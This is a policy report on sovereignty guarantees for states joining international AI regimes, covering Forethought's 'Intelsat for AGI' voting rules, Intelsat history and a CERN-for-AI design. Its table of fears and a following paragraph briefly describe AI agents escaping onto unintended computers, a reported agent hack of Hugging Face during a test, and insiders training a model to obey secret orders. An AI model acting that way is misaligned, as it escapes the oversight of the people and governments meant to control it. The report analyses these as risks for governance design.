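# Sovereignty guarantees for states that join international AI development regimes

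## What a sovereignty guarantee is and why states ask for one

A sovereignty guarantee is a promise, right or physical arrangement meant to assure a state that an international regime will not take away its control of its own affairs. Such guarantees have come up in AI policy because researchers have proposed that states build the most advanced systems together or agree on limits to who may build them. Either course would require concessions from a government, which might have to send money and engineers abroad, stop certain projects at home, or let inspectors into its data centres. Before signing, the government wants to know that the regime, or the regime's strongest member, will not rule it, cut it off or spy on it.

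In this report, a *joint project* is an organisation through which several governments fund, oversee and own the development of advanced AI. A *limits agreement* is a treaty that caps or bans some AI development and does not provide for building any AI. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people across nearly all fields. *Compute* means the chips and data centres that train and run AI, or the amount of calculation they perform. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model, so much of the argument about guarantees concerns where the weights are stored and who has a copy.

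On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would from then on call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to the Indian Express column *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. When the White House writes "SI", it means AI in general.

### Three meanings of sovereignty

Legal independence means that no other state has authority over a country's laws, and that its government can sign or refuse treaties in its own name. Luxembourg and the United States have it equally. Freedom from outside interference means that foreigners do not in fact sway the country's decisions, whether through threats, espionage or tampering with the systems it relies on. The practical capacity to act alone means having the chips, electricity, engineers and data to carry out what the government decides. Luxembourg has little of this capacity for frontier AI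 (the most capable models of the day), and its legal independence does not provide it.

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, similarly divides the slogan "sovereign AI" into three parts. He sees national control over data centres and cloud services as mainly a matter of resilience, and largely compatible with international coordination. He is more worried by the ambition to train top-class models at home, because a state in a race has less reason to accept outside safety rules. The third part is the right to set national rules on deployment, data and content, which he thinks leads most directly to fragmented regulation. The first two parts concern capacity, and the third concerns legal independence. His division omits interference, the sense of sovereignty most at stake when a ministry relies on a foreign company's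 model for its daily work.

Every treaty limits what a state may do, but international courts have long held that this alone does not reduce the state's sovereignty. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, Germany had refused to let a steamship carrying munitions to Poland through the Kiel Canal, arguing that the Treaty of Versailles could not take away its right to do so as a neutral state. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany, holding that the power to bind oneself by treaty is an attribute of sovereignty. In 1931, Dionisio Anzilotti, a judge on the same court, wrote in an opinion on a planned customs union between Germany and Austria that a state remains independent however many obligations it takes on, as long as they do not place it under another state's legal authority. He treated de facto dependence as a separate matter.

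For AI regimes, the main problem is de facto dependence. Suppose a state accepts a cap on the size of its training runs. It has given up some freedom but can still refuse next year's proposal. It could lose that ability in several ways. The founding treaty may let a majority impose new duties on a member that voted against them. The state's hospitals, banks and army may come to rely on a system that others can switch off, so that refusing would be legal but ruinous. Or another state may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every other actor, after which nobody needs the smaller state's agreement. A government can consent freely to a treaty and still find itself in any of these positions ten years later, so it wants a guarantee mostly to protect its ability to refuse future proposals.

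The *Wimbledon* judgment also shows that a state with poor alternatives can legally give up a great deal by treaty. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power, under threat of renewed war, and the court still treated its consent as binding.

### Five fears

The worries that lead governments to ask for guarantees fall into five groups. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Fear | Example | Members | Outsiders |
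|---|---|---|---|
| Being cut off | In a trade dispute, the host government orders the project's data centres to stop serving one partner. | Yes: they may lose a service they have come to rely on | Yes: they may never get the service |
| Domination by the strongest member | The leading state uses the project's systems to force a neighbour to accept its terms in a border dispute. | Yes, though they have some say inside | Yes, with no say |
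| Seizure by insiders | The director and a few engineers train the model to take secret orders from them. | Yes: their money and chips built it | Yes, with no means of checking |
| Loss of control to AI systems | Agents under test break out and take over computers that nobody meant them to reach. | Yes | Yes |
| Exposure of secrets through inspection | An inspector looking for banned training runs learns what the army is computing. | Yes | Only if they accept inspection |

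Some of this has already happened in milder forms. Foreign users of American models were cut off in 2026. War can cut off access just as a supplier's decision can. Stauffacher describes strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, after which banking, payments, transport and logistics failed in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting. On loss of control, Aguirre (2026), who heads the campaigning Future of Life Institute, points in *Statement* to that summer's hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out during a test run by OpenAI. Domination and seizure by insiders are still only forecasts. Some writers argue that the first AGI project could grow into a world government, and if they are right, the fear of domination outweighs the others.

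Members and outsiders fear the same dangers to different degrees. A member has paid in, may hold no copy of the weights, and has opened its facilities to inspection, so it has the most to lose from a faction inside the project or an inspector who leaks secrets. An outsider can refuse inspections unless it seeks *good standing*, the status of a non-member that follows the regime's rules and so receives its benefits. Domination seems a greater risk for outsiders because they have no vote and no staff in the project, but a weak member in a regime with a very strong one may not be much better off. AI systems that escape control threaten members and outsiders equally, though members may learn of the problem sooner.

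Outsiders could easily be the majority. Stauffacher cites a UN advisory body's 2024 finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. He thinks most nations will refuse a binding regime on extreme risks if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping others from getting it. He points to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions in exchange for a promise of peaceful technology. Many in the Global South think that promise has been poorly kept. He concludes that access to AI must be "real, funded, and early" to be credible. Such access addresses the fear of being cut off but not the other four fears.

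A state cannot simply ask for the maximum of every protection, because a measure that eases one fear can worsen another. If every member holds a copy of the model weights, no host can cut the others off, but a thief or a faction has more places to try to get them. Close inspection reassures states that nobody is building in secret, but it also shows foreigners the inside of sensitive sites.

### The choice between dependency and weakness

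*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) argues that staying out of an international AI regime is no safer for a mid-sized economy than joining one. The memo describes two bad positions for a state that can neither develop its own frontier models nor get the hardware to train them.

*Dependency* follows if the state adopts American or Chinese systems. The supplier can copy sensitive data that passes through its models, degrade or stop the service, keep the best capabilities for itself and press for worse terms of trade. Its values and design choices also end up in every application that others build on its models. *Weakness* follows if the state holds back to avoid dependency. The leading AI states may use AI to make breakthroughs in productivity, science and military operations, and the gap may widen quickly if AI speeds up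 its own development. Uppsala University (2026), where one of the memo's authors works, restated the choice in stronger terms in August, saying that a state that limits adoption risks falling irreversibly behind and, at the extreme, could lose entire economic sectors and its military credibility.

The case rests heavily on the distribution of compute. Abecassis and colleagues give the United States about 75% of world AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They also give counts for October 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip:

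| | Compute, October 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 |
| China | 231,000 |
| The other six G7 countries together | 79,000 |

On these counts the United States had almost fourteen times as much compute as its six G7 partners combined. The figures are more than a year old, and capacity is growing quickly. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. These would greatly increase its total, but the effect on its share would depend on how much the United States and China add in the meantime. National totals can also mislead because a government has less control over a data centre on its soil if the owner is foreign. The authors distinguish compute located abroad from compute owned by foreigners, and advise their proposed partnership to use as little of either as it can.

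In this dilemma, the risk of weakness depends on how capable AI becomes. Many experts expect superhuman general AI within five to ten years, according to Abecassis and colleagues, who call such claims highly uncertain. If progress slowed, a state that bought little foreign AI would be less efficient but could probably live with that. Dependency would still be a risk, because suppliers can already restrict a service.

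Open models may offer an option between the two. Many developers publish their models' weights, and a state that has downloaded them can keep running the models whatever the supplier's government decides. Abecassis and colleagues accept that this reduces dependence on foreigners, but they object that some licences forbid certain uses (Meta's Llama licence rules out most military applications) and that security agencies will probably press to stop the release of open models once these become dangerous enough. They also say that open models trail the closed frontier, though their estimates of the gap are inconsistent. They put it at more than six months in a comparison of strategies, but at only three months for some models and capabilities in a later passage.

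Stauffacher sees more promise in open models. He says a country gets most of the developmental value of AI, at a fraction of the cost, by adapting them to its own languages, legal system, farming and health care. China releases several of its leading models with open weights, and Switzerland has published the weights, data and training methods of its Apertus model. The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different uses. A health ministry can work well with a model that is six months old, but a cyber defence agency may not be able to if its attacker has the newest one. The dilemma is therefore sharper for a state that expects to need frontier capability in defence and security than for one mainly concerned with clinics and schools.

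Abecassis and colleagues use the dilemma to argue that what they call bridge powers should pool resources in a partnership. These states, which others call *middle powers*, have real AI talent and resources but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Even in the partnership Abecassis and colleagues propose, a member would still rely on its partners, including whichever one hosts the machines. That may well be better than relying on Washington or Beijing, but this dependence is why a prospective member asks for guarantees before it joins.

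### Where governments stand in December 2026

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint appeal, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and several newspapers counted signatures as countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published a day after the launch, gave the number of countries as 21.

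The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. They address sovereignty only indirectly, when they say they want to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The appeal does not specify who would vote in the new institution, what its inspectors could see or how a state might leave. It is not binding and creates no agency, as *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes.

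The absence of the United States, China, Britain, France and India from the signatories at the launch matters more than the signatures. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it was under the UN. He had reason to be cautious, because President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week, as Aguirre notes.

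Meanwhile, Washington and Beijing agreed on their own formal AI dialogue during Trump's visit to China in May, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported, and held a first exchange in September alongside trade talks. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments published accounts of the outcome, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) sets side by side. The closely matching accounts describe a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a direct channel for AI incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, gives 27 November as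 the date of the next round.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. The same article quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

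Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describes the new rules as covering chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. American rules therefore apply to machines in third countries, whose governments do not decide alone whom those data centres may serve. That same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive small circles in AI, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Her complaint expresses an outsider's fear of being shut out, even though China has the world's second-largest stock of compute.

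So far, the dialogue gives other states little to rely on. The two governments that control about nine tenths of AI compute have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has accepted a published limit on what it may build, and neither has promised third countries anything.

Smaller ties are also multiplying. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. Australia, whose prime minister had signed the September appeal, agreed on an AI dialogue with China in November. None of these arrangements is a joint project with shared funding, oversight and ownership, which still seems to exist only as a proposal. In August, Uppsala University described such a project as an option open to mid-sized economies. Canada and Finland have come a little closer than most. In a joint statement of April 2026,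 which the AI Governance Tracker summarises, they agreed to "explore collaboration on frontier AI models".

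## A coalition led by the United States, with checks on major decisions

The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, so a joint project could hardly lead the field without it. The most detailed plan for bringing in the United States is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation through which the United States and its allies built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

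The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the note, describes it as work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to pursue. He is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, but he includes them, with a draft treaty, in case a sudden change in political mood leads governments to set up such a project in a hurry.

### Why Washington and its allies might both sign

Under the plan, other countries would influence a small number of decisions and the United States would make the rest. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that this would secure most of the benefits of an international project while being more feasible and less bureaucratic. A government that leads in a technology is unlikely to hand control of it to a committee. If it would accept only a few checks, those would protect other states better than a longer list that would never take effect.

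Forethought compares the plan with three alternatives. A UN-led project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but governments are less likely to agree on one, and it could stall in the Security Council. Regulated private companies would innovate more and concentrate power less, but they would race one another, whereas a single developer could slow down at dangerous moments. The third alternative, an AGI project run by the US government alone, matters most to a prospective member. US allies would have no vote on how the systems behave or whom they obey, and at worst they would lose all power over their own future.

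A coalition may also be less likely than a single country to slide into dictatorship. Each member fears domination by the others and will insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want authoritarian rule, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random.

The United States would gain funding, researchers and chips from a coalition. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and partners could share that cost. Foreign researchers might be more willing to work on a project in which their own governments had a say. An agreement with the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment could give the project priority access to both. Allies could also put pressure on the United States by withholding equipment, closing their markets to AI products or starting a rival programme, as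 France, Germany, Spain and Britain did with Airbus to compete with Boeing.

The author concedes that many of these threats are far from likely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe superintelligence is close. He adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, since the plan requires so little of the United States. Those light requirements make the plan more feasible, but they leave the other members worse off because they do little to constrain the United States.

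In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that the *intelligence explosion*, a burst of rapid progress once AI systems do AI research, will be fairly muted. He also thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to lead companies to build systems that pursue the goals people intend.

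### Founders, training limits and the interim term

The plan has nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany join them because of their place in the chip supply chain. Ideally, several of the smaller democracies would first form a coalition, then bargain with the United States as a bloc.

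Taiwan is not a founder, despite its importance in chipmaking, because its absence might make China more willing to take part. It could buy in later under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in exchange for chip factories. China, the European Union and very large companies could also buy in.

Members agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, per training run. To train a model above that threshold, a member needs the project's approval and must accept oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Members could therefore still train large models for other purposes. The project can change the threshold as algorithms improve.

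The coalition would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the technical work. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. To stop the United States from taking over, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights and have access to kill switches for the data centres.

The draft treaty requires a larger majority for nine kinds of major decision:

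- which company develops the AGI
- what limits to set on the *model specification*, the written rules that developers train a model to follow, including whom it obeys
- when to deploy a model
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to turn away a would-be member that is willing to pay and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
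- whether to amend the treaty
- how to enforce the project's agreements

The item on the model specification bears most directly on sovereignty, because members could use it to rule out systems loyal to one country or one person. The list of major decisions omits approval of large outside training runs and changes to the 10^27 limit, both of which an ally would care about. Under the draft's wording, the American majority could settle both, so a founding member that wanted to train a large national model would in effect need Washington's permission.

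These arrangements are temporary. Members must make definitive ones within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner, and an expert committee can decide whether AGI has arrived. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that the arrangements are temporary because, if the first AGI project did grow into a world government, designing that government well would be very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. The draft treaty sets out no principles for the later arrangements and does not specify what happens if governments miss the deadline.

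### The promises to states outside

A state outside the project is in good standing if it can show that it has not tried to train a model above the limit without permission, and if it has not launched cyber attacks or other aggression against members. In return, it receives:

- a share of the profits, from the 10% of equity that the project sets aside for such states
- the right to buy access to the models that the project chooses to open, and to trade in products that AI has helped to develop
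- a commitment not to use AI, or capabilities that result from it, to violate any country's national sovereignty or to persecute people at home
- a fair share of resources that become valuable because of AI

Half of the 10% is split equally among countries and half by population. If 150 countries qualified, each would get about 0.033% from the equal half, which might still be a great deal of money if AGI transforms the world economy. Members have other advantages, including the right to buy frontier chips. A non-member in good standing therefore gets access to models on someone else's machines, but no promise of the hardware to run its own.

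These benefits also protect the members. Governments that expect a foreign-controlled world government may steal model weights, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack data centres. Forethought hopes that a share in the gains and a credible assurance of sovereignty will make such actions less attractive.

The sovereignty commitment is one sentence long, and the draft does not define a violation, name a judge or set a penalty. It is also unclear whether any such promise could hold against a far stronger party. A country not in good standing does not receive the commitment and is excluded from all AI-related trade. The project's members decide by vote who is in good standing, so a government that quarrelled with the project could lose its protection and its trade access together.

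### Counting the votes

Each country's voting power is proportional to its equity. The United States holds 52%, the other eight founders together hold 15%, and states in good standing share 10%. The project sells the remaining 23% in stages to other states, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone.

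Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The strength of that check depends on who buys the 23%, because equity in private hands drops out of the count:

| Who buys the 23 points | Votes in existence | American share | Further votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| States buy them all | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| States buy 10 and companies buy 13 | 87 | 59.8% | 6 |
| Companies buy them all, or nobody has bought any yet | 77 | 67.5% | None |

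In the first case, the United States could reach the threshold with the support of all eight other founders, whose 15 points slightly exceed the 14.7 it needs. Opponents would need more than 33.3 points to block it. The other founders and the states in good standing have only 25 points together, so they would also need support from states that had bought in.

In the last case, the United States passes the threshold alone. Because the sales happen in stages, it would also do so on the project's first day. Other states would have to buy more than one point to bring the American share below two thirds.

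The table assumes that states in good standing can vote with their 10%, which is uncertain because Forethought ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If the 10% carries no votes and no state has bought any of the 23%, the United States holds 52 of the remaining 67 percentage points, or nearly 78% of the votes. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment get seats on the governing board, and few non-members would reach that with their share of the 10%.

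The other check, according to the plan's summary, is that a major decision needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes. That means six of the nine founders, so the United States would need the support of five partners, and any four founders could block a decision however little equity they held. This is a much stronger protection than the weighted vote, but the draft treaty text omits it and requires only two thirds of the vote share.

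The omission may be an oversight in a rough draft, but without a founders' clause the United States, with 67.5% of the votes, could write the limits on the model specification, decide who is in good standing and amend the treaty, including the article on voting. Even with the clause, only founders would gain a veto. In every version, the other members hold at most 48% of the votes, so they could not enforce the agreement against the United States by vote.

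### How Intelsat worked

In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system, and the next year Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to establish it with other nations. The United States could have built the system alone, but according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it invited partners mainly to win over developing countries in the Cold War. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

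European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and decided to bargain together. Twenty-two of them invited the Americans and Canadians to a meeting in Rome in February 1964, according to the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964). The United States had drafted an agreement for the meeting, and Chayes reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that American officials had shown it in London, Paris, Bonn and Rome. The interim agreement opened for signature that August, two years after Congress acted.

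Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. New members could take up to 17% in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%, but it also reports a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, which implies an initial share of about 61%.

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reprints the system's voting rules. Most matters needed only a simple majority, but fourteen, including the type of satellite, budgets, launches and large contracts, needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 more. After 60 days without agreement, 8.5 extra votes were enough for some of the fourteen. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

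This rule protected allies better than a two-thirds threshold would have, because the United States needed extra votes from other countries to pass a reserved matter, however large its own share. If the AGI treaty used the same rule when only 77 votes existed, the United States would need 12.5 of the 25 votes held by other countries, whereas it would need none of them under the draft treaty's two-thirds rule.

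Besides votes, allies received satellite service and a return on their investment, and they could own and run their own ground stations. Their companies could compete for contracts. When bids were equal in quality, price and timing, the agreement called for spreading the work among members roughly in proportion to their shares. Within the satellite system, members could also use inventions from these contracts without paying royalties, except those related to launchers.

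The United States had promised to renegotiate in exchange for a quick deal on favourable terms. The interim agreement set a target of January 1970 for definitive terms, but these took effect only in February 1973, and the interim rules stayed in force in the meantime. Abbott Washburn, who negotiated for the United States, told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had until then been "very much a creature of the United States". By the time of the talks it had some 69 members, and they wanted a truly international organisation.

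They largely got one. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the definitive terms. Each state had one vote in an assembly that dealt with general policy. On the board that ran the system, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States lost its veto because, even with 40% of the votes, it needed three other governors to be sure of blocking a decision. COMSAT's role as manager ended in 1979.

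Members also argued over satellites outside the common system, much as members of an AGI project might argue over outside training runs. Europe depended on American rockets until it had its own launcher, and from 1965 a presidential order barred US launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. In a document in the US National Archives, an official advised that COMSAT vote against a proposal that would have required Europe to consult Intelsat before building a regional system, but not to get its approval.

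Washington later softened its position. According to a letter in US State Department records, it assured Europe that it would launch European satellites whenever Intelsat had made no negative finding, even if the United States had voted for one. France and Germany launched a regional satellite on an American rocket in 1974, and by 1979 Europe had its own launcher, Ariane. Regional systems and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001. In 2025 the satellite operator SES completed its purchase of what remained, according to Space Intel Report, which attributed the deal to competition from Starlink.

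### Where the comparison fails

Forethought names several differences between satellites and AGI. The economic gains from AGI could be far larger, which makes even a small share attractive. Its military uses matter more, so Washington may be less willing to share it. Governments built much of the early satellite technology themselves, whereas private companies lead in AI. The United States also depends on allies for chips and chipmaking machines, which gives them more bargaining power than they had in 1964. That power may not last, because the United States could develop its own chip industry or acquire enough chips to develop AGI.

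Timing is a more serious problem for the interim term. In the 1960s every party expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait. The AGI treaty allows up to five years after AGI arrives to negotiate new terms. By then the United States, with most of the votes and half of the machines, might be further ahead than ever, and its partners would be renegotiating from their weakest position. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

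If the project turned against a country that had signed away its right to train frontier models, that country would also have no fallback comparable to those available under Intelsat. A country that disliked Intelsat's decisions risked only worse or more expensive telephone links, and over time it could turn to cables or regional satellites.

The political motive also differs. The United States shared its satellites to win goodwill in the Cold War, whereas President Trump has rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A group of allies could still prepare a common position for a later administration, which is the first step in the plan.

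### Objections on legitimacy, bureaucracy and leaks

The nine founders have just under a tenth of the world's population, and Forethought accepts that the arrangement is unjust to most of the rest. It defends the arrangement mainly on grounds of feasibility, arguing that democratic control by the whole world would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and that pressing for it could make any shared project less likely. That defence is reasonable if the realistic alternative is an American project with no partners, but weaker if a broader agreement on limits or a partnership without the United States is possible.

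Forethought also argues from the number of people represented. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents hundreds of millions of people multiplies that number by more than a hundred million, while expanding the coalition to represent all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This argument concerns moral diversity, meaning the range of values that shape the future. It does not help a government work out who can overrule it, because a state with no vote is as exposed to a coalition of nine countries as it is to a single country.

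Another argument is that a worldwide vote might carry more risk of authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of being governed by a strongman or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. But 31% is still high, and support for a strong leader at home is weak evidence of how a government would vote on a model specification.

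Forethought proposes weighted votes, noting that with one vote per country, around a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. It would fix the weights in advance because AI might allow populations, including digital ones, to grow very fast, and a country could otherwise gain control by increasing its population. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could become badly out of proportion over time.

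Critics can also object that an international project would be slow. It might fall behind its competitors or lose control of its systems through bad management. Forethought proposes limiting the shared decisions and starting with few members. Intelsat supports this approach up to a point, since it achieved global coverage in 1969, eight years after Kennedy's commitment. For AGI, however, the shared decisions include the most urgent ones. If six of nine founders must approve deploying a model, a deadlock prevents its release, which may be the safer outcome. But enforcement requires the same majority, so a deadlock over a violation would help whoever is breaking the rules.

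Leaks are harder to answer, because every additional partner gives spies another place to look. Governments may protect the technology better than companies do, and a state with a share in the project has less reason to steal from it. The Five Eyes countries have long experience of handling one another's secrets, but four of the nine founders are outside that group. Intelsat's members shared satellite inventions but withheld their most sensitive technology, that for launchers, which could also carry nuclear weapons. An AGI project could likewise share revenue and model access while keeping the weights and training methods closed. Its members would then have less to leak, but they would depend more on machines that Washington largely controls.

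## A partnership of middle powers that builds its own systems

In a coalition led by Washington, the United States could outvote its partners on most questions and would host half the machines. Middle powers that find those terms too weak could pool their resources and build frontier systems themselves.

The argument for middle powers building their own systems is that a state controls its AI only if it owns a share of a frontier system. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) derives this from two premises: the best systems give whoever controls them a decisive economic and military advantage, and the United States has become too volatile for any ally to rely on its supply. If both are true, a state that doesn't own a frontier system is at the mercy of someone who does. Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, had disputed these premises but came to take them more seriously in June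 2026, when a US export-control order took a leading model offline for domestic reasons and allies lost access to it.

Abecassis and colleagues, whose co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reach a similar conclusion by comparing four ways for a middle power to obtain advanced AI:

| Strategy | Distance from the frontier | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | Weak | Low at first |
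| Adopt open models | More than six months behind, perhaps increasingly so | Less foreign dependence, but still some | Low |
| Back a national champion | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partial, and the company may need foreign owners | High, since each country builds its own infrastructure |
| Join a multinational partnership | At the frontier, with pooled resources and well-chosen research | Strong, through shared governance and guaranteed access | Shared |

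The partnership is the only one of the four that does well in every column. It is also the only one that nobody has tried, so its place at the frontier is a forecast.

A cheaper plan would be to stay a few months behind the leaders and copy them. Abecassis and colleagues think this would become harder over time, because the leader can pay for its next model out of revenue, while the follower needs continual subsidies and its whole economy runs on less efficient tools. Leicht adds that followers learn a lot by using the leading models, which they could not do if a government restricted those models to favoured customers.

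### Sharing the training and keeping the use at home

A partnership makes economic sense because training a model costs the same however many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the memo on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Countries can split the cost of training, and each can then run the model as much as it needs. Sharing the finished model also helps with sovereignty, since a member could run it on its own machines, alongside its tax or health records.

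Members would pool three things:

- **Compute.** Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already has 24,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), and other public machines are on the way. Data centres in different countries can share some training work over a network, though concentrated machines still perform slightly better.
- **Talent.** Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. This figure flatters the partnership, because it would count a Canadian who had spent twenty years in California and had no wish to leave.
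- **Data.** Most training text is public, but labelling by experts is expensive, and members could split the bill.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, so that enough good researchers work in the same place. States would contribute money, machines, data or staff. They might receive equal licences to the results, or licences in proportion to their contributions. Appointed leaders would run the project under the members' oversight without waiting for consensus on every decision. Because the partnership could not match American spending, it would bet on neglected research, such as making models reliable enough for sensitive government work.

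The founders would still have to decide whether members receive a copy of the model or connect to a central service. The paper assumes licences for illustration. A government with its own copy could keep using the model after a quarrel with its partners, whereas one that connected to a central service would have replaced its dependence on a foreign supplier with dependence on a multinational one.

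### Membership terms in "CERN for AI"

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes an institution in much more detail. The plan is named after the European particle-physics laboratory. The institution's founding members would be EU states and their partners in the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

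Full members would vote and have access to the models that need the tightest security. Partial members would pay much less and could join only lower-security work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both tiers would have to meet criteria set in advance, which might include democracy and the rule of law.

A board of political representatives, one from each member state, would have final control. A supermajority would have to approve each nominee, so a government might not be able to send the person it wanted. Votes could depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have a seat and break ties. The board would appoint and dismiss the executive director, admit members, and approve important decisions about scaling up or releasing models. Two expert boards would advise it, but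 no outside body would formally oversee it.

Founders would have extra protection, because expansion and other strategic changes could require a supermajority among them as well as among all full members. The board could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it. Grounds for expulsion include passing on technology without permission and "deliberate obstruction" of the mission. The danger for a small state is that a majority might treat its persistent opposition as obstruction.

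The legal basis would be Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU set up a "Joint Undertaking", a type of body meant for public-private research. This form allows competitive salaries, private money and non-EU members. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, uses it and was running ten months after being proposed, whereas a new treaty organisation could take years. But Britain, Switzerland and Canada would belong to a body whose founding regulation the EU could amend without them.

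### What states give up in CERN and Airbus

The original CERN charges its members according to national income but gives each of them one vote, so large states get no extra voting power for their larger payments. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the council sets the scale of payments every three years by a two-thirds majority, which means a state may have to pay under a scale it voted against. The council may cap any member's share, and a state pays only for the programmes it joins. Members also promise not to give instructions to the staff, who work for the organisation alone.

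In return, nobody can change the convention without the written acceptance of every member. New members need unanimous approval, and no state has to share information if it thinks that would harm its security. The International Court of Justice hears disputes that the council cannot settle.

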